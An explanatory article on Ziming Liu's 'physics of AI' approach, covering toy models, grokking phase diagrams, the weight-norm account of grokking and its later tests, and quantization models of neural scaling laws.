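# Ziming Liu's "physics of AI": studying neural networks as physical systems

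## What Liu means by "physics of AI" and how the method works

Physics of AI is an approach to understanding artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, that borrows its methods from physics. A researcher simplifies a network until it is easy to control, measures many things about it during training, guesses at a pattern, and tests the guess with a new experiment. Ziming Liu, a physicist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses the name for the study of which models, on which data, show which phenomena, and why. "Physics of AI" is also the title of a talk whose abstract, on Microsoft Research's page *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, describes nearly the same method, with controlled experiments first and then toy mathematical models.

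Liu studied physics at Peking University and then, from 2021 to 2025, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under the physicist Max Tegmark. Tsinghua University's *Ziming LIU* lists Liu as an assistant professor. In the MIT thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science* (2025), Liu worries that AI systems are black boxes, so that the people who build them lack scientific grounds for their designs and the people who use them must ask, "How can we trust systems we do not understand?" Liu divides the response into three areas. Science for AI borrows from mathematics, physics and neuroscience to design more transparent networks, such as the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). Science of AI tries to explain the odd behavior of existing networks. AI for science uses networks to find conservation laws and symmetries in data. Physics of AI belongs mainly to the science of AI,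 where Liu's group hopes to develop theories from "highly controllable 'toy' experiments" and use those theories to design better algorithms, according to Tsinghua University's *Liu Ziming AI Science Research Group*.

### Training, and three ideas from magnets

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and runs examples through the formula. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. Many training methods add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. The goal is generalization, meaning a low loss on examples not used in training. A low loss on the training examples doesn't show that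 a network generalizes, since a large network can memorize them.

A researcher can read every weight in a neural network at every training step, but there are millions or billions of them and they all interact. Physicists had the same problem with magnets. Iron loses its magnetism above the Curie temperature, and no one could hope to derive this by following every electron. The Ising model replaces each atom with an arrow, s = +1 or −1, and neighboring arrows lower the energy when they point the same way: E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ, where the sum runs over neighboring pairs and J sets the strength of the interaction. Heat disrupts this alignment. The model leaves out almost all the chemistry, yet on a flat grid the arrows still line up below a sharp critical temperature. Liu gives it as his leading example of a toy model in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026).

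An effective theory simplifies further by describing the whole grid with one number, m, the average of the arrows. It assumes that each arrow is influenced only by this average. If every arrow has z neighbors and T is the temperature in units of energy, then m = tanh(zJm/T). Above T = zJ, the only solution is m = 0, which means no magnetism. Below it, two magnetized solutions appear. The theory correctly predicts that a square grid has a transition, but puts it at T = 4J, while the exact value is about 2.27J.

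A phase diagram shows which behavior occurs at which settings. For a magnet, the axes might be temperature and external magnetic field. For a neural network, they might be learning rate and weight decay, with one region where the network generalizes promptly, another where it only memorizes, and a third where it memorizes first and generalizes much later. Researchers call this late generalization grokking, and in his thesis Liu treats it as a phase that changing the settings can remove.

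### The 2023 statement

Liu first set out the method in June 2023, in an essay and a talk. A theory compresses past observations into something short enough to store and pass on, and it predicts new ones. Liu (2023), in *What does a good ML theory look like?*, scores predictions with a formula from information theory. If the old theories gave an event probability p_old and the new theory gave it p_new, the new theory gains log(p_new/p_old) when the event happens. A theory gains about ten bits by confidently predicting an outcome that the old theories gave a one-in-a-thousand chance, and almost nothing by predicting one they already expected. Liu's essay *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics* (2023) supports the preference for risky predictions with a line from a 1964 article in *Science*: "A theory which cannot be mortally endangered cannot be alive." Liu's own example is the prediction that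 the delay in grokking varies inversely with weight decay, which looked too simple to be true but was confirmed by experiments.

By this standard, Liu finds two classical theories of learning inadequate. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning gives a worst-case bound on how many examples are needed to guarantee a small error with high probability. Statistical mechanics computes the typical case. Liu objects that both assume we know the set of rules the learner can choose from, the true rule, and how the learner picks among the candidates. In deep learning, the set depends on the architecture, and both the structure of real data and the preferences that training builds in are unclear. The objection is slightly overstated for PAC learning, since some versions don't require the true rule to be among the candidates. The part about how the learner chooses is stronger, because two networks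 with the same training loss can generalize very differently.

Liu instead proposes a mindset more than a theory, summed up in five words: reality, simplicity, dynamics, intuition and control. Researchers start from observed behavior and look for the one or two variables that matter. Because a trained network has a history, they also ask how it reached its present state. They prefer a mental picture to a proof, and then design an experiment that could show that the picture is wrong. The tools of physics are optional, and Liu has said more than once that the mindset matters more than the equations.

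### The method step by step

By the end of 2025, Liu's emphasis had shifted from developing theories to recording observations. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025), he compares AI to astronomy in the time of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the planets' positions before Kepler found regularities in the data and Newton explained them. Even the observations of AI are poor, since most people log only a handful of performance scores. Bigger models kept getting better, so the field could advance without understanding them. Liu calls the result a "cognitive debt" that the field will eventually have to make up.

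Within days, Liu followed with a practical guide, *Physics of AI – How to Begin* (2026), which breaks an experiment into model, data and phenomena. "Model" covers the architecture and everything about training, including the optimizer and the loss function. Liu groups these together to leave more room for the other two. Data are either real or synthetic, and with synthetic data the researcher knows exactly how they were generated. Phenomena range from biology-like to physics-like. Biology-like phenomena often depend on the data. One example is an induction head, a part of a language model that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Physics-like phenomena, such as the spectrum of a weight matrix, often do not depend on the data.

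The next step is to choose observables, the quantities to measure. This is difficult because researchers need to know of a phenomenon to decide what to measure, but they need measurements to notice it. Liu suggests several ways to start. One is to turn a vague idea into a count, such as measuring "feature learning" by the number of neurons that behave non-linearly. Another is to reproduce a known effect and watch for side effects, which is how people studying grokking accidentally found sudden spikes in the loss. Researchers can also log the usual statistics on real data. Or they can take a toy task, imagine a sensible way for a network to solve it, and measure something that would show whether the actual network solves it that way.

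When an effect turns up, Liu first asks whether the data or the model causes it, counting the random seed as part of the model. Changing one thing and rerunning the experiment often settles this. He then forms hypotheses, which have to predict something new, and the loop starts again. Liu counts an effect as understood when predictions are "broadly consistent" with new results, but admits that the meaning of "broadly" varies with mood. Sometimes a matching trend is enough, and sometimes the numbers have to match. That difference is big by the 2023 standard, under which correctly guessing that a curve will go up rather than down counts for one bit.

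The toy-model essay classifies toy models in AI by whether the network, the data or both are simple. Simplifying the data is possible because AI researchers, unlike physicists, can redesign the data they study.

| Data | Network | Who works there, on Liu's map |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | Much of machine-learning theory |
| Simple | Complex | Controlled tasks for realistic language models |
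| Complex | Simple | Traditional science |
| Complex | Complex | Mainstream AI |

Everything above the bottom row counts as a toy. Liu wants to start by cataloging how simple networks train on simple data, then move to complex networks on simple data, and only then study real AI systems. Liu calls the move to complex networks "almost trivial" once the catalog exists, because it only combines known parts and corrects for their interactions. That looks optimistic, since in physics the interactions are usually the hard part.

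*When should I use physics of AI?* (2026), a later post by Liu, ranks research in five levels by how much it reveals about the mapping from configurations (architecture, learning rate and so on) to measurements. At level 1, people watch performance and tune blindly. At level 2, they log more quantities, but in isolated experiments. At level 3, they use controlled experiments and toy models to learn how the mapping behaves. At level 4, they invert the mapping to work out the best configuration for a given goal. At level 5, they extend it with new kinds of model. Liu thinks the easy gains from levels 1 and 2 are mostly gone, and that level 3 is the way to reach levels 4 and 5, though it may yield nothing practical for a while.

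### A worked example: the unigram model

Liu's blog post *Unigram toy model is surprisingly rich* (January 2026) applies the method to a minimal version of language modeling. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Liu draws each token independently from a vocabulary of V tokens, so the current token carries no information about the next one. The i-th most common token has probability pᵢ ∝ i^(−α). When α = 1, this is Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies in natural language. The network can learn only the token frequencies, so the lowest possible loss is the entropy, L_min = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

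The network is nearly as simple. Each token i has an input vector Eᵢ and an output vector Uᵢ, both of dimension D, and the score for token j after token i is the dot product of Eᵢ and Uⱼ. If the input and output vectors are separate, one dimension is enough for an exact solution, with every Eᵢ equal to 1 and every Uⱼ equal to log pⱼ. Liu mostly makes each token's two vectors equal, as some real language models do, and then no exact solution of this kind exists. With V = 10 and D = 1, training still brought the loss down to about the entropy.

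Several behaviors of large language models still appeared. With V and D both 100, the vectors occupied far fewer dimensions than were available, and fewer still at higher learning rates. The excess loss fell as a power of training time, L − L_min ∝ t^(−β). The exponent β was smaller for larger vocabularies and larger for steeper frequency curves. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 over the last 1,000 of 3,000 steps helped, especially when D was larger.

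Liu's boldest step is to apply the analysis to a real model. Practitioners usually "warm up" the learning rate by starting low and raising it. An earlier paper on warmup had found that without it, the loss drops fast and then sticks near 7.5. Liu computed the entropy with α = 1 and V = 50,304, the vocabulary size of the small language model NanoGPT, and got 7.57. His hypothesis is that large early steps may trap the network in a state where it has learned only the token frequencies. The numerical match is less convincing than it looks, because the entropy depends heavily on α. The same formula gives about 8.6 at α = 0.9 and about 6.5 at α = 1.1. Measuring the token frequencies in the actual training text would be a fairer test and would take little work.

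### Why so few phenomena are on record

An experiment like this would be hard to publish as a conference paper, and Liu thinks that is the main reason AI has so few well-known phenomena. Reviewers reward better performance or a good story. A good story needs either universality, shown by finding the effect in many settings, or surprise, which is rare and can't be planned. Liu admits to spending an inordinate amount of time packaging results into stories and discarding findings that didn't fit one.

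Liu's remedy is to publish the fragments. In January 2026 Liu published 28 blog posts, most of them small experiments. Liu asks for work that others can reproduce, ideally with one notebook and an ordinary processor. Liu also wants people to keep studying a toy model after it gives the result they hoped for, because most stop at that point and miss anything they weren't looking for.

Liu also distinguishes physics of AI from mathematics. In Liu's view, theorists simplify networks until they can prove something about them, and the simplified versions often no longer match real networks. Liu would rather describe many aspects of a system roughly than one exactly. Physics of AI is harder to distinguish from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. In *What's the difference* (2026), Liu objects that people's idea of interpretability is too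 narrow, that some of the work amounts to storytelling, and that the field has no agreed standard for when an explanation is complete. Researchers in physics of AI would record phenomena first and explain them later, at every level from single neurons to whole networks. But the two fields overlap, and they differ mostly in order and emphasis. Liu's own list of phenomena includes induction heads, and Liu would happily drop the new name if interpretability widened to include this work.

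### Do small models say anything about large ones?

The main objection is that a finding in a toy model may vanish in a large one, or appear there for a different reason. Liu's first answer is to interpolate between the two models, changing one thing at a time, and to study the point where the behavior changes, if it does. In one project that Liu supervised, a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) behaved oddly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A student replaced both the data and the network at once, using points in a plane and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network. The odd behavior reappeared, but no one could tell whether it had the same cause. Liu advised keeping a complex network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class. This procedure is sensible, but it is not itself evidence that toy-model findings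 carry over to large models, and Liu does not report how the project turned out.

Liu also answers that, as models grow, an effect may become more pronounced (expansion), fade (shrinkage) or turn into something else (transformation). Critics point to shrinkage, while Liu is betting on the other two. Expansion is easy to test. Transformation is harder to test, because almost any effect in a large model could be said to come from some effect in a small one unless researchers specify beforehand what should turn into what. Liu and co-authors have tried to extend findings from toy models to larger ones. For instance, *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applies a toy account of slow training to real language models.

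Liu admits to having "no clue" yet how to characterize the links between levels, and would side more firmly with the advocates of scale if every effect turned out to shrink. Liu also said the method should be used "when it works," agreeing with a student who doubted that it suits every problem.

The most direct test so far comes from a neighboring program. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, working at Meta, trained realistic language-model architectures on artificial data. ICML's *Physics of Language Models* describes this approach as splitting intelligence into dimensions and making synthetic data for each. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) cites frictionless planes and Galileo's tower as precedents. At the scale universities can afford, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, chance alone can move a benchmark score by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to hide most differences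 between designs. So Allen-Zhu built five tasks that each test one skill. Depo, for example, gives the model a scrambled chain of links and asks for the item k steps on, without letting it write out intermediate steps. The tasks led to "Canon layers", a lightweight addition that mixes each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it.

Allen-Zhu (2026) then tested the predictions at larger scale. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* reports 64 training runs, using models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one to two trillion tokens of real text. The predictions from models under 100 million parameters largely held. In every setting, the worst Transformer (the standard language-model design) with Canon layers had a higher average score on 13 benchmarks than the best one without them. Gated linear attention, a simple alternative to the Transformer, caught up with a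 more elaborate one when Canon layers were added, as predicted from the small runs.

This is good evidence for expansion, but it supports only part of Liu's program. Allen-Zhu simplified the data and kept the architectures realistic, and the findings that carried over were mostly a ranking of designs, not an account of how training unfolds. A skeptic could also cite one result as a sign that toy data can make a skill look far easier to acquire than it is in practice. Small Transformers with Canon layers learned to follow several links when their synthetic data taught it, while the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, pretrained on web text and not trained further, scored only about 50% on a two-link question where guessing scores 33%. Allen-Zhu attributes the low score to a lack of suitable examples in the web text.

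### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a second physics-like program, with stricter aims than Liu's. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, and point to solvable special cases, informative limits such as infinitely wide networks, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of training settings, and behavior that recurs across very different systems. They share a good deal with Liu. They cite the Ising model, tell newcomers to run experiments constantly, and warn that conference reviewers tend to undervalue simplicity, which is close to Liu's complaint.

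Liu differs from Simon and colleagues on what counts as success. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory that starts from first principles and makes quantitative predictions. "No mechanics is a qualitative science," they write, whereas Liu will sometimes settle for a trend. They also expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. Liu begins with small handcrafted cases, so if they are right, some of what Liu is cataloging will be true only of toy models.

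The post *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a reply to their paper that is not about Liu, bears on the analogy that both programs use. It calls deep learning in many ways "the opposite of physics", because physicists usually find the limiting cases before the general law, while in deep learning the general law, the rule that updates the weights, is there from the start. Liu makes the same observation and finds it encouraging, because the basic parts are known and everything can be measured. But it does strain the comparison with Tycho and Newton, since AI already has the underlying equations and lacks a usable description of their large-scale behavior.

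Simon and colleagues also give what may be the best argument for small experiments. Under the usual way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. Theorists solved this problem with a scheme called μP, which specifies how the initial weights and learning rates should change with width. Under μP, the best base learning rate stays nearly constant, so engineers can tune a narrow network and reuse the settings on a wide one.

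## Grokking: phase diagrams, an effective theory and a prediction

Liu's main worked example of this method in 2023 was grokking. The year before, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI had trained small networks to fill in the blanks in tables of arithmetic. One of their tasks was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The network is trained on some of the sums and tested on the rest. Each number is given to it as an arbitrary symbol, so before training it has no information that 5 is next to 4. Power and colleagues found that a network could fit all its training sums quickly, fail on the others for a very long time, and then abruptly get them right, which they called grokking.

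Manir and Rupa (2026) give a clear recent example in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They trained a small MLP on 20% of the 9,409 sums modulo 97. The network fitted its training sums within about 1,000 steps but got only about 20% of the others right. Its accuracy on those didn't pass 99% until step 33,000. The early 20% probably came from memorized sums rather than partial understanding. The network adds together the vectors for the two numbers, so it gives 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 the same answer, and about a fifth of the test sums are training sums with the numbers swapped.

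### Numbers as particles

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, asked how such a network can generalize at all. Their toy model learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. Each number i has a trainable embedding vector Eᵢ. The model adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the result to a decoder, an MLP that has to produce the answer.

Suppose that 6 + 8 = 14 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. The decoder has learned to output 14 when it receives E₆ + E₈. If training happens to move the embeddings so that E₅ + E₉ lands on the same point, the decoder will output 14 for that sum too, without ever having seen it. The general condition is

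Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ whenever i + j = m + n.

Geometrically, the four embeddings form a parallelogram. When every such condition holds, the embeddings are evenly spaced along a straight line. Liu and colleagues counted the parallelograms in trained networks with one-dimensional embeddings, and could predict a network's accuracy well from that count and the training set.

They then wrote an effective theory that leaves out the decoder altogether and treats the embeddings as particles that act on one another. In place of the real loss, the particles move downhill on

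ℓ_eff = (1/Z₀) × the average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|², with Z₀ = Σ|Eₖ|².

The average runs over pairs of training sums with the same answer. Dividing by Z₀ stops the particles from satisfying every condition by collapsing to a single point.

This loss is simple enough to solve. The motion separates into independent patterns, and each pattern dies away as e^(−λt) at its own rate λ. Two of the rates are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole ruler breaks none of the conditions. The next smallest, λ₃, is the rate of the slowest remaining pattern, so the time to generalize should be proportional to 1/λ₃. If the training set contains too few sums with matching answers, λ₃ is zero as well. The embeddings can then satisfy every condition without lining up, and the network never generalizes.

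For random training sets, the theory predicted a threshold at about 22 of the 55 distinct sums, or 40%. Real training runs changed sharply at about the same fraction. This is impressive because the threshold comes from counting equations, not from fitting a curve to the runs. The theory was less accurate on timing. It correctly predicted that more data would bring generalization sooner, but the predicted step counts only roughly matched the actual ones.

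The 40% figure is specific to this toy model. Liu and colleagues found a threshold near 50% for permutations of three objects, and later work puts it near 25% for transformers learning modular addition. The toy model also has addition built in, so it only has to learn where to place the numbers. Because the theory assumes a decoder that already fits the training data, it can't explain by itself why fitting comes so much earlier than generalizing.

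### Four phases of learning

To study the delay, the same researchers trained the toy model at many settings and drew phase diagrams with the decoder's learning rate (0.00001 to 0.01) on one axis and its weight decay (0 to 10 or 20, depending on the task) on the other. They kept the embeddings' learning rate fixed at 0.001. They sorted each run into one of four phases by when its accuracy passed 90%.

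| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay under 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorization | Yes | No | n/a |
| Confusion | No | No | n/a |

A fast decoder with little weight decay memorized, since it could fit the training sums before the embeddings organized. With heavy weight decay, a fast decoder couldn't fit even the training sums. Grokking occurred in a band between comprehension and memorization, for both addition and permutations. Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking is a symptom of badly chosen settings. They supported this with a transformer learning addition modulo 53, where strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the time to generalize below 1,000 steps and removed the delay.

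The comparison with physics is looser here than for the data threshold, because the line between comprehension and grokking is a chosen cutoff. A delay of 999 steps counts as comprehension and a delay of 1,001 as grokking. A magnet's behavior, by contrast, changes at the Curie temperature regardless of where anyone draws a line. The diagram is still a good guide to tuning.

### Clocks and pizzas

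A diagram of this kind does not distinguish between networks that generalize quickly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that such networks can learn different algorithms. In the networks they analyzed, which were trained on addition modulo 59, the embeddings usually formed circles, with the number a at angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/59.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found networks that add the two angles, as a clock hand does. The network's score for a candidate answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism (the part that sets how much each token draws on the others).

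The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network only has to find which slice of the circle contains the midpoint. It needs absolute values for this, which ordinary layers compute easily. The score becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)). The extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, is nearly zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the center, where all the slices meet. Networks compensate by using several circles at once.

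Researchers can use that factor to tell the algorithms apart, because only Pizza scores depend on a − b. In a transformer whose attention Zhong and colleagues had held constant, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

They then added a parameter that varies attention smoothly from constant to normal. Networks used the Pizza below a certain value and the Clock above it, and this boundary rose as the networks got wider. Accuracy was perfect on both sides, so the usual performance curves would not have shown the change. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and some networks probably mixed the two algorithms. The diagram therefore covers only part of the range of possible solutions, and nobody had explored the rest.

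### Omnigrok and the inverse weight-decay law

Liu also wanted one variable that would explain the delay on any kind of data. As he recalls in *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics*, he first considered the number of examples the network had memorized, but he could not measure it. The number of parameters would not work because it stays fixed during training. He settled on the weight norm as a stand-in for complexity, and found that the norm rose while the network memorized and fell when the network generalized.

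In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) developed a mechanism from this observation. They fixed the norm at each of many values, trained the network as well as they could under that constraint, and recorded the training and test losses. Plotted against the norm, training loss formed an L, falling from high values at small norms to nearly zero around a critical value w_c and then staying flat. Test loss formed a U with its lowest point near w_c. Above w_c, a network can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new examples.

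A network that starts there quickly reaches some solution with almost no training loss, after which the loss barely pushes on the weights. Weight decay is the only force left. Liu (2023), in *Physics of deep learning*, derives the delay in a few lines. If γ is the weight decay, the norm w obeys

dw/dt = −γw, so w(t) = w₀e^(−γt).

Setting w(t) equal to w_c and solving for the time gives

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

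For a network that starts at four times the critical norm w_c, t is ln 4/γ, which is about 139 when γ = 0.01 and about 1,386 when γ = 0.001. Cutting weight decay to a tenth therefore makes the delay ten times as long. The starting norm matters much less. Doubling it to 8w_c raises t only from about 139 to 208 when γ = 0.01. In AdamW, a standard training algorithm, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, so that product replaces γ when t counts steps.

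Liu and colleagues tested this inverse relation, which Liu gives as an example of a risky prediction, on a toy problem where one small network learned to imitate another. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it. The relation also held over roughly two orders of magnitude for a transformer on modular addition. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it held for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1. Below that range, the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts, perhaps because training favors simpler solutions even without weight decay.

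The mechanism also suggested that training on few examples, starting from large weights, could produce grokking on ordinary data. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 of MNIST's 60,000 images with enlarged initial weights, and test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training images. On 1,000 movie reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, the network fitted its data within about 100 steps and began to generalize at around 1,000. The team also saw a late drop in test loss on a chemistry dataset, with initial weights three times the usual size and no weight decay. In most of these cases the effect was weaker than in arithmetic.

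Modular addition shows grokking even without enlarged weights. Liu and colleagues explain this by the quality of the embeddings. For addition modulo p, the decoder has to memorize on the order of p² separate sums when the embeddings are disorganized, but only about p when they are organized. A weight norm that suits disorganized embeddings is therefore too large for organized ones. To remove grokking, they started a transformer at 0.8 times its usual norm and rescaled the weights after every step to keep it there. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

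### A second measure of complexity

A year later, *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) replaced the weight norm as a measure of a network's complexity. A network made only of linear layers can have a huge norm and still compute only a linear function. The paper instead proposed counting roughly how many different linear functions a network uses across its inputs.

To compute this "linear mapping number", they move in a straight line from one input to another and measure how straight the path of the outputs is. A score of 1 means that the network applies the same linear rule to both inputs. They collect the scores for all pairs in a matrix, scale its eigenvalues to sum to 1, compute their entropy S in bits, and define the number as 2^S. If the inputs fall into c equal groups, each with its own rule and no connection to the others, the linear mapping number is c.

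On three tasks (addition modulo 31, permutations of four objects, and the bitwise logic operation XOR), the number fell steadily between memorization and generalization. It had a nearly linear relationship with test loss, which the weight norm did not. In the XOR task, it also rose and fell again after the network had generalized, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was switching between three and four rules for each of the five digits, but they left checking the network's internals for later.

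The new measure is easier to interpret than the norm but harder to use. It is informative only at the first hidden layer, and it comes with no formula for the delay. It describes compression well, but the researchers didn't try raising or lowering it to see whether the timing changed, so they haven't shown that compression causes generalization.

### Testing the weight-norm account

*Omnigrok* presents the mismatch between the two loss curves as the cause of grokking. Later experiments support the narrower claim that the weight norm strongly affects when networks without normalization layers generalize on modular arithmetic. The mismatch does not explain grokking in general, because networks can also generalize while their norms rise.

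Manir and Rupa found that weight decay mattered most among the controls they varied, and that it worked only in a narrow range, with too little or too much preventing grokking. They also trained five copies of a two-layer network with identical settings and different random seeds. Four had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not generalize in the 400,000 steps allowed. The formula can't explain this spread, because the starting norm enters it only through a logarithm, so small differences in the norm can't produce a tenfold change in the delay.

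Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, tested the logarithmic formula directly. They measured its constants at one setting and predicted the delay in 26 other runs, whose delays spanned a 41-fold range. The average error was 17.7%, about as small as the random variation between runs allows. They had to correct the formula because, under AdamW, the norm of a one-layer transformer shrank at only about 0.24 times the simple rate. This correction would raise a predicted delay of 1,386 steps to almost 5,800. They also found that, for the network to generalize, the norm has to fall and the weights have to change direction, by about 47 degrees in their main setting. When they froze the norm or switched off weight decay after memorization, the direction changed by only about 12 degrees and none of the six runs generalized, while all three normal runs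 did.

A follow-up by an overlapping team suggests that holding the norm fixed delays grokking but does not prevent it. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first trained an MLP on addition modulo 59 without constraining its norm, which was about 54.6 when the network generalized. In new runs, they rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of this value. The typical run generalized after 1,492 steps at a multiple of 0.85, 4,077 at 1.00, 13,426 at 1.15 and 27,925 at 1.30. Over most of this range, each increase of 0.1 in the multiple roughly doubled the number of steps.

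This is the best evidence that the norm matters causally, since the researchers set it themselves. It also undermines the idea that a network has to reach a critical norm, because the networks generalized at every norm tested. Anyone who had stopped at 20,000 steps would have concluded that the highest norm made generalization impossible, and stopping too early could also explain part of the right-hand side of *Omnigrok*'s U. The norm at which free networks generalize fell from 63 to 49 as weight decay rose from 0.3 to 3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus went from 29 to 97. Starting with small weights made no lasting difference because the norm drifted back, so it had to be kept low throughout training.

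Other experiments show that networks can generalize without their norm falling. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked, then used its outputs to teach a second transformer arithmetic modulo 107. The second network generalized without weight decay and with a steadily rising norm, even when it saw only 20% of the sums, too few for it to generalize without the teacher. So a solution that generalizes need not have a small norm. The experiment is less informative about why a network without a teacher takes so long to generalize, because the teacher supplies much of what the student would otherwise have to discover. Without a teacher or weight decay, the network did not grok in 15,000 steps.

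*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (NeurIPS 2025) makes the argument without using a teacher. It compares memorization to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a disordered glass, and generalization to the glass slowly settling into a more stable state. Its physics-inspired training algorithm eliminated the delay without constraining the norm and found high-norm solutions that generalize. It also reports no entropy barrier between memorizing and generalizing, meaning that the network need not pass through a bottleneck of rare states. This counts against theories that treat grokking as an abrupt transition like freezing. The high-norm solutions are a bigger problem for Liu's account, because the slow drift described in *Omnigrok* doesn't require a barrier.

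Truong and colleagues list further counterexamples. Satvik Golechha reported grokking on MNIST and movie reviews without weight decay and with a rising norm. Pascal Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking by rewarding other kinds of simplicity, such as having few non-zero weights, and the norm often grew there too.

The evidence from ordinary data has weakened as well. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) reexamined the MNIST example by repeatedly training a fresh, simple classifier on the network's internal representations. This classifier got worse before the late rise in test accuracy, which means the oversized initial weights and small dataset were damaging the representations. The network ended at about 80% accuracy. Chou and colleagues contrast this with 98% for an older method, although that figure is typical of training on all 60,000 images. The delay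 disappeared under standard training, as *Omnigrok* also predicts, but the damaged representations cast doubt on whether MNIST and the arithmetic tasks show the same phenomenon. On the arithmetic tasks, representations improved gradually from early on, while the final layer quickly fit the training data. This matches the 2022 picture fairly well, in which the embeddings organize slowly and the decoder learns fast.

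Normalization layers, which nearly all large language models have, limit the account further. They rescale the signals inside a network, so many of the weights can grow or shrink with little effect on the output. When Truong and colleagues added these layers to a small transformer, the total norm at the moment of generalization no longer settled near one value, and holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. Without the layers, holding the norm at 1.15 instead of 0.85 times its usual value delayed grokking from 718 steps to about 74,000.

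## Scaling laws and the order in which skills are learned

Grokking is easiest to see in small networks on artificial tasks. Scaling laws describe much larger networks, and AI developers use them to decide how big a model to train and on how much data. A neural scaling law states that a network's loss falls as a power of some resource, such as its number of parameters N:

L(N) = L_∞ + c/N^α.

L_∞ is the loss that remains no matter how large the network gets, since no model can predict text perfectly. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of language models (2022) found exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for training data. With an exponent of 0.34, using ten times as many parameters cuts the reducible part of the loss, c/N^α, by a little more than half.

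A theory of scaling has to explain why the loss falls as a power law rather than, for example, exponentially. It also has to explain the value of the exponent and predict where the law fails. Ziming Liu has led or co-written several such theories, which differ on whether the power law comes from the data or from the network.

### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, trace neural scaling laws to the data. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list, which a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most used units first. They also assume that the k-th most used unit helps with a fraction p_k ∝ k^−(α+1) of predictions.

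If every missing unit costs the same amount of loss each time it is needed, the excess loss after n units is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ ∫_n^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α/α.

If α = 1, the second unit is a quarter as common as the first, and the third is a ninth as common. The units after the tenth account for 5.8% of all uses, and those after the hundredth for 0.6%. Learning ten times as many units cuts the excess loss about tenfold.

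If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, reaching the n-th skill requires a dataset proportional to n^(α+1), so the loss falls more slowly with data, with exponent α/(α+1). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

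Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. In each, a small network had to compute whether three specific bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly and roughly as predicted. So the mechanism works on data that the researchers built to have the assumed structure.

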